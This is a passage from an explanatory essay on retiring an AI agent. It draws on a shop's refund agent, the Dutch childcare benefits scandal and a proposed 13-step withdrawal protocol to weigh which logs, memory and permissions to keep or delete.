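Data debris is the kind most like a dangling reference, because another program may keep acting on it. If the outside firm imports the "frequent returner" labels, its own system may refuse refunds because of judgements made by an agent that no longer exists. Neither revoking the agent's access nor keeping its name would prevent this. Somebody has to find the labels and decide whether to remove them.

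Frimpong's better-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority selected benefit claims for fraud checks with an algorithm that counted dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

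The case shows that harm can continue long after a system is gone. But much of the damage happened while the algorithm was in use, so the case can't show how much harm a better shutdown would have prevented. Frimpong's other example, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it disadvantaged women, provides even less evidence of lasting effects. Frimpong acknowledges that no public account shows whether the tool affected hiring after Amazon withdrew it.

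Frimpong proposes a 13-step withdrawal protocol. It begins with formally deciding to withdraw the system and freezing a copy of its outputs and decision logs. Later steps include checking current records and routines for traces of the system, giving people a way to challenge past decisions, and naming an officer responsible for the remaining risks. For an agent, it seems better to appoint that officer at the start, because somebody has to decide what to stop and what to preserve.

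Nobody has tested the protocol, and Frimpong doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily, because it asks them to document their own failures. Large customers or regulators might have to require it, and honest reports would need some legal protection. The shop's retirement plan has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a manager who looks for wrongly refused refunds may find that the shop owes people money.

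### Keeping or deleting the records

If a customer complains in June about a refund the agent refused in January, the shop needs to know what the agent did and which rule it applied. Under both Frimpong's protocol and *Authorization Architectures*, the shop would keep records of this after retiring the agent. These records also help the shop find the cause of a problem that appears only later, such as a double refund in the annual accounts.

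One reason to delete the agent is that somebody could use a surviving identity to bring it back, as South warns. Another is privacy, since the agent's memory may contain customers' addresses and complaints. If the shop keeps that memory in an archive with no owner, the archive may be forgotten too, and a thief could steal the data from it.

These arguments conflict little because they mostly concern different things. An identity, key or permission can let somebody act, while a log only describes what happened. South also recommends keeping audit trails. The shop can therefore delete the agent's identity and permissions but keep its logs, after removing any secrets from them. Before deleting them, it should record the agent's owner and purpose in the archive, because a log that identifies the agent only by an account number is hard to interpret once the account is gone. The archive also needs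 an owner and a deletion date. The shop can base that date on how long customers have to complain and how long the law requires it to keep records.

The agent's memory is harder to divide this way, because it contains personal data and may explain the agent's decisions. The note that customers have 30 days to return an item could be the only explanation for a refund the agent approved after three weeks. The shop could keep that note with the logs and delete the customer details that nobody needs. It should not leave the whole memory store where a colleague could connect it to a new agent, because the new agent might apply the old 30-day rule.
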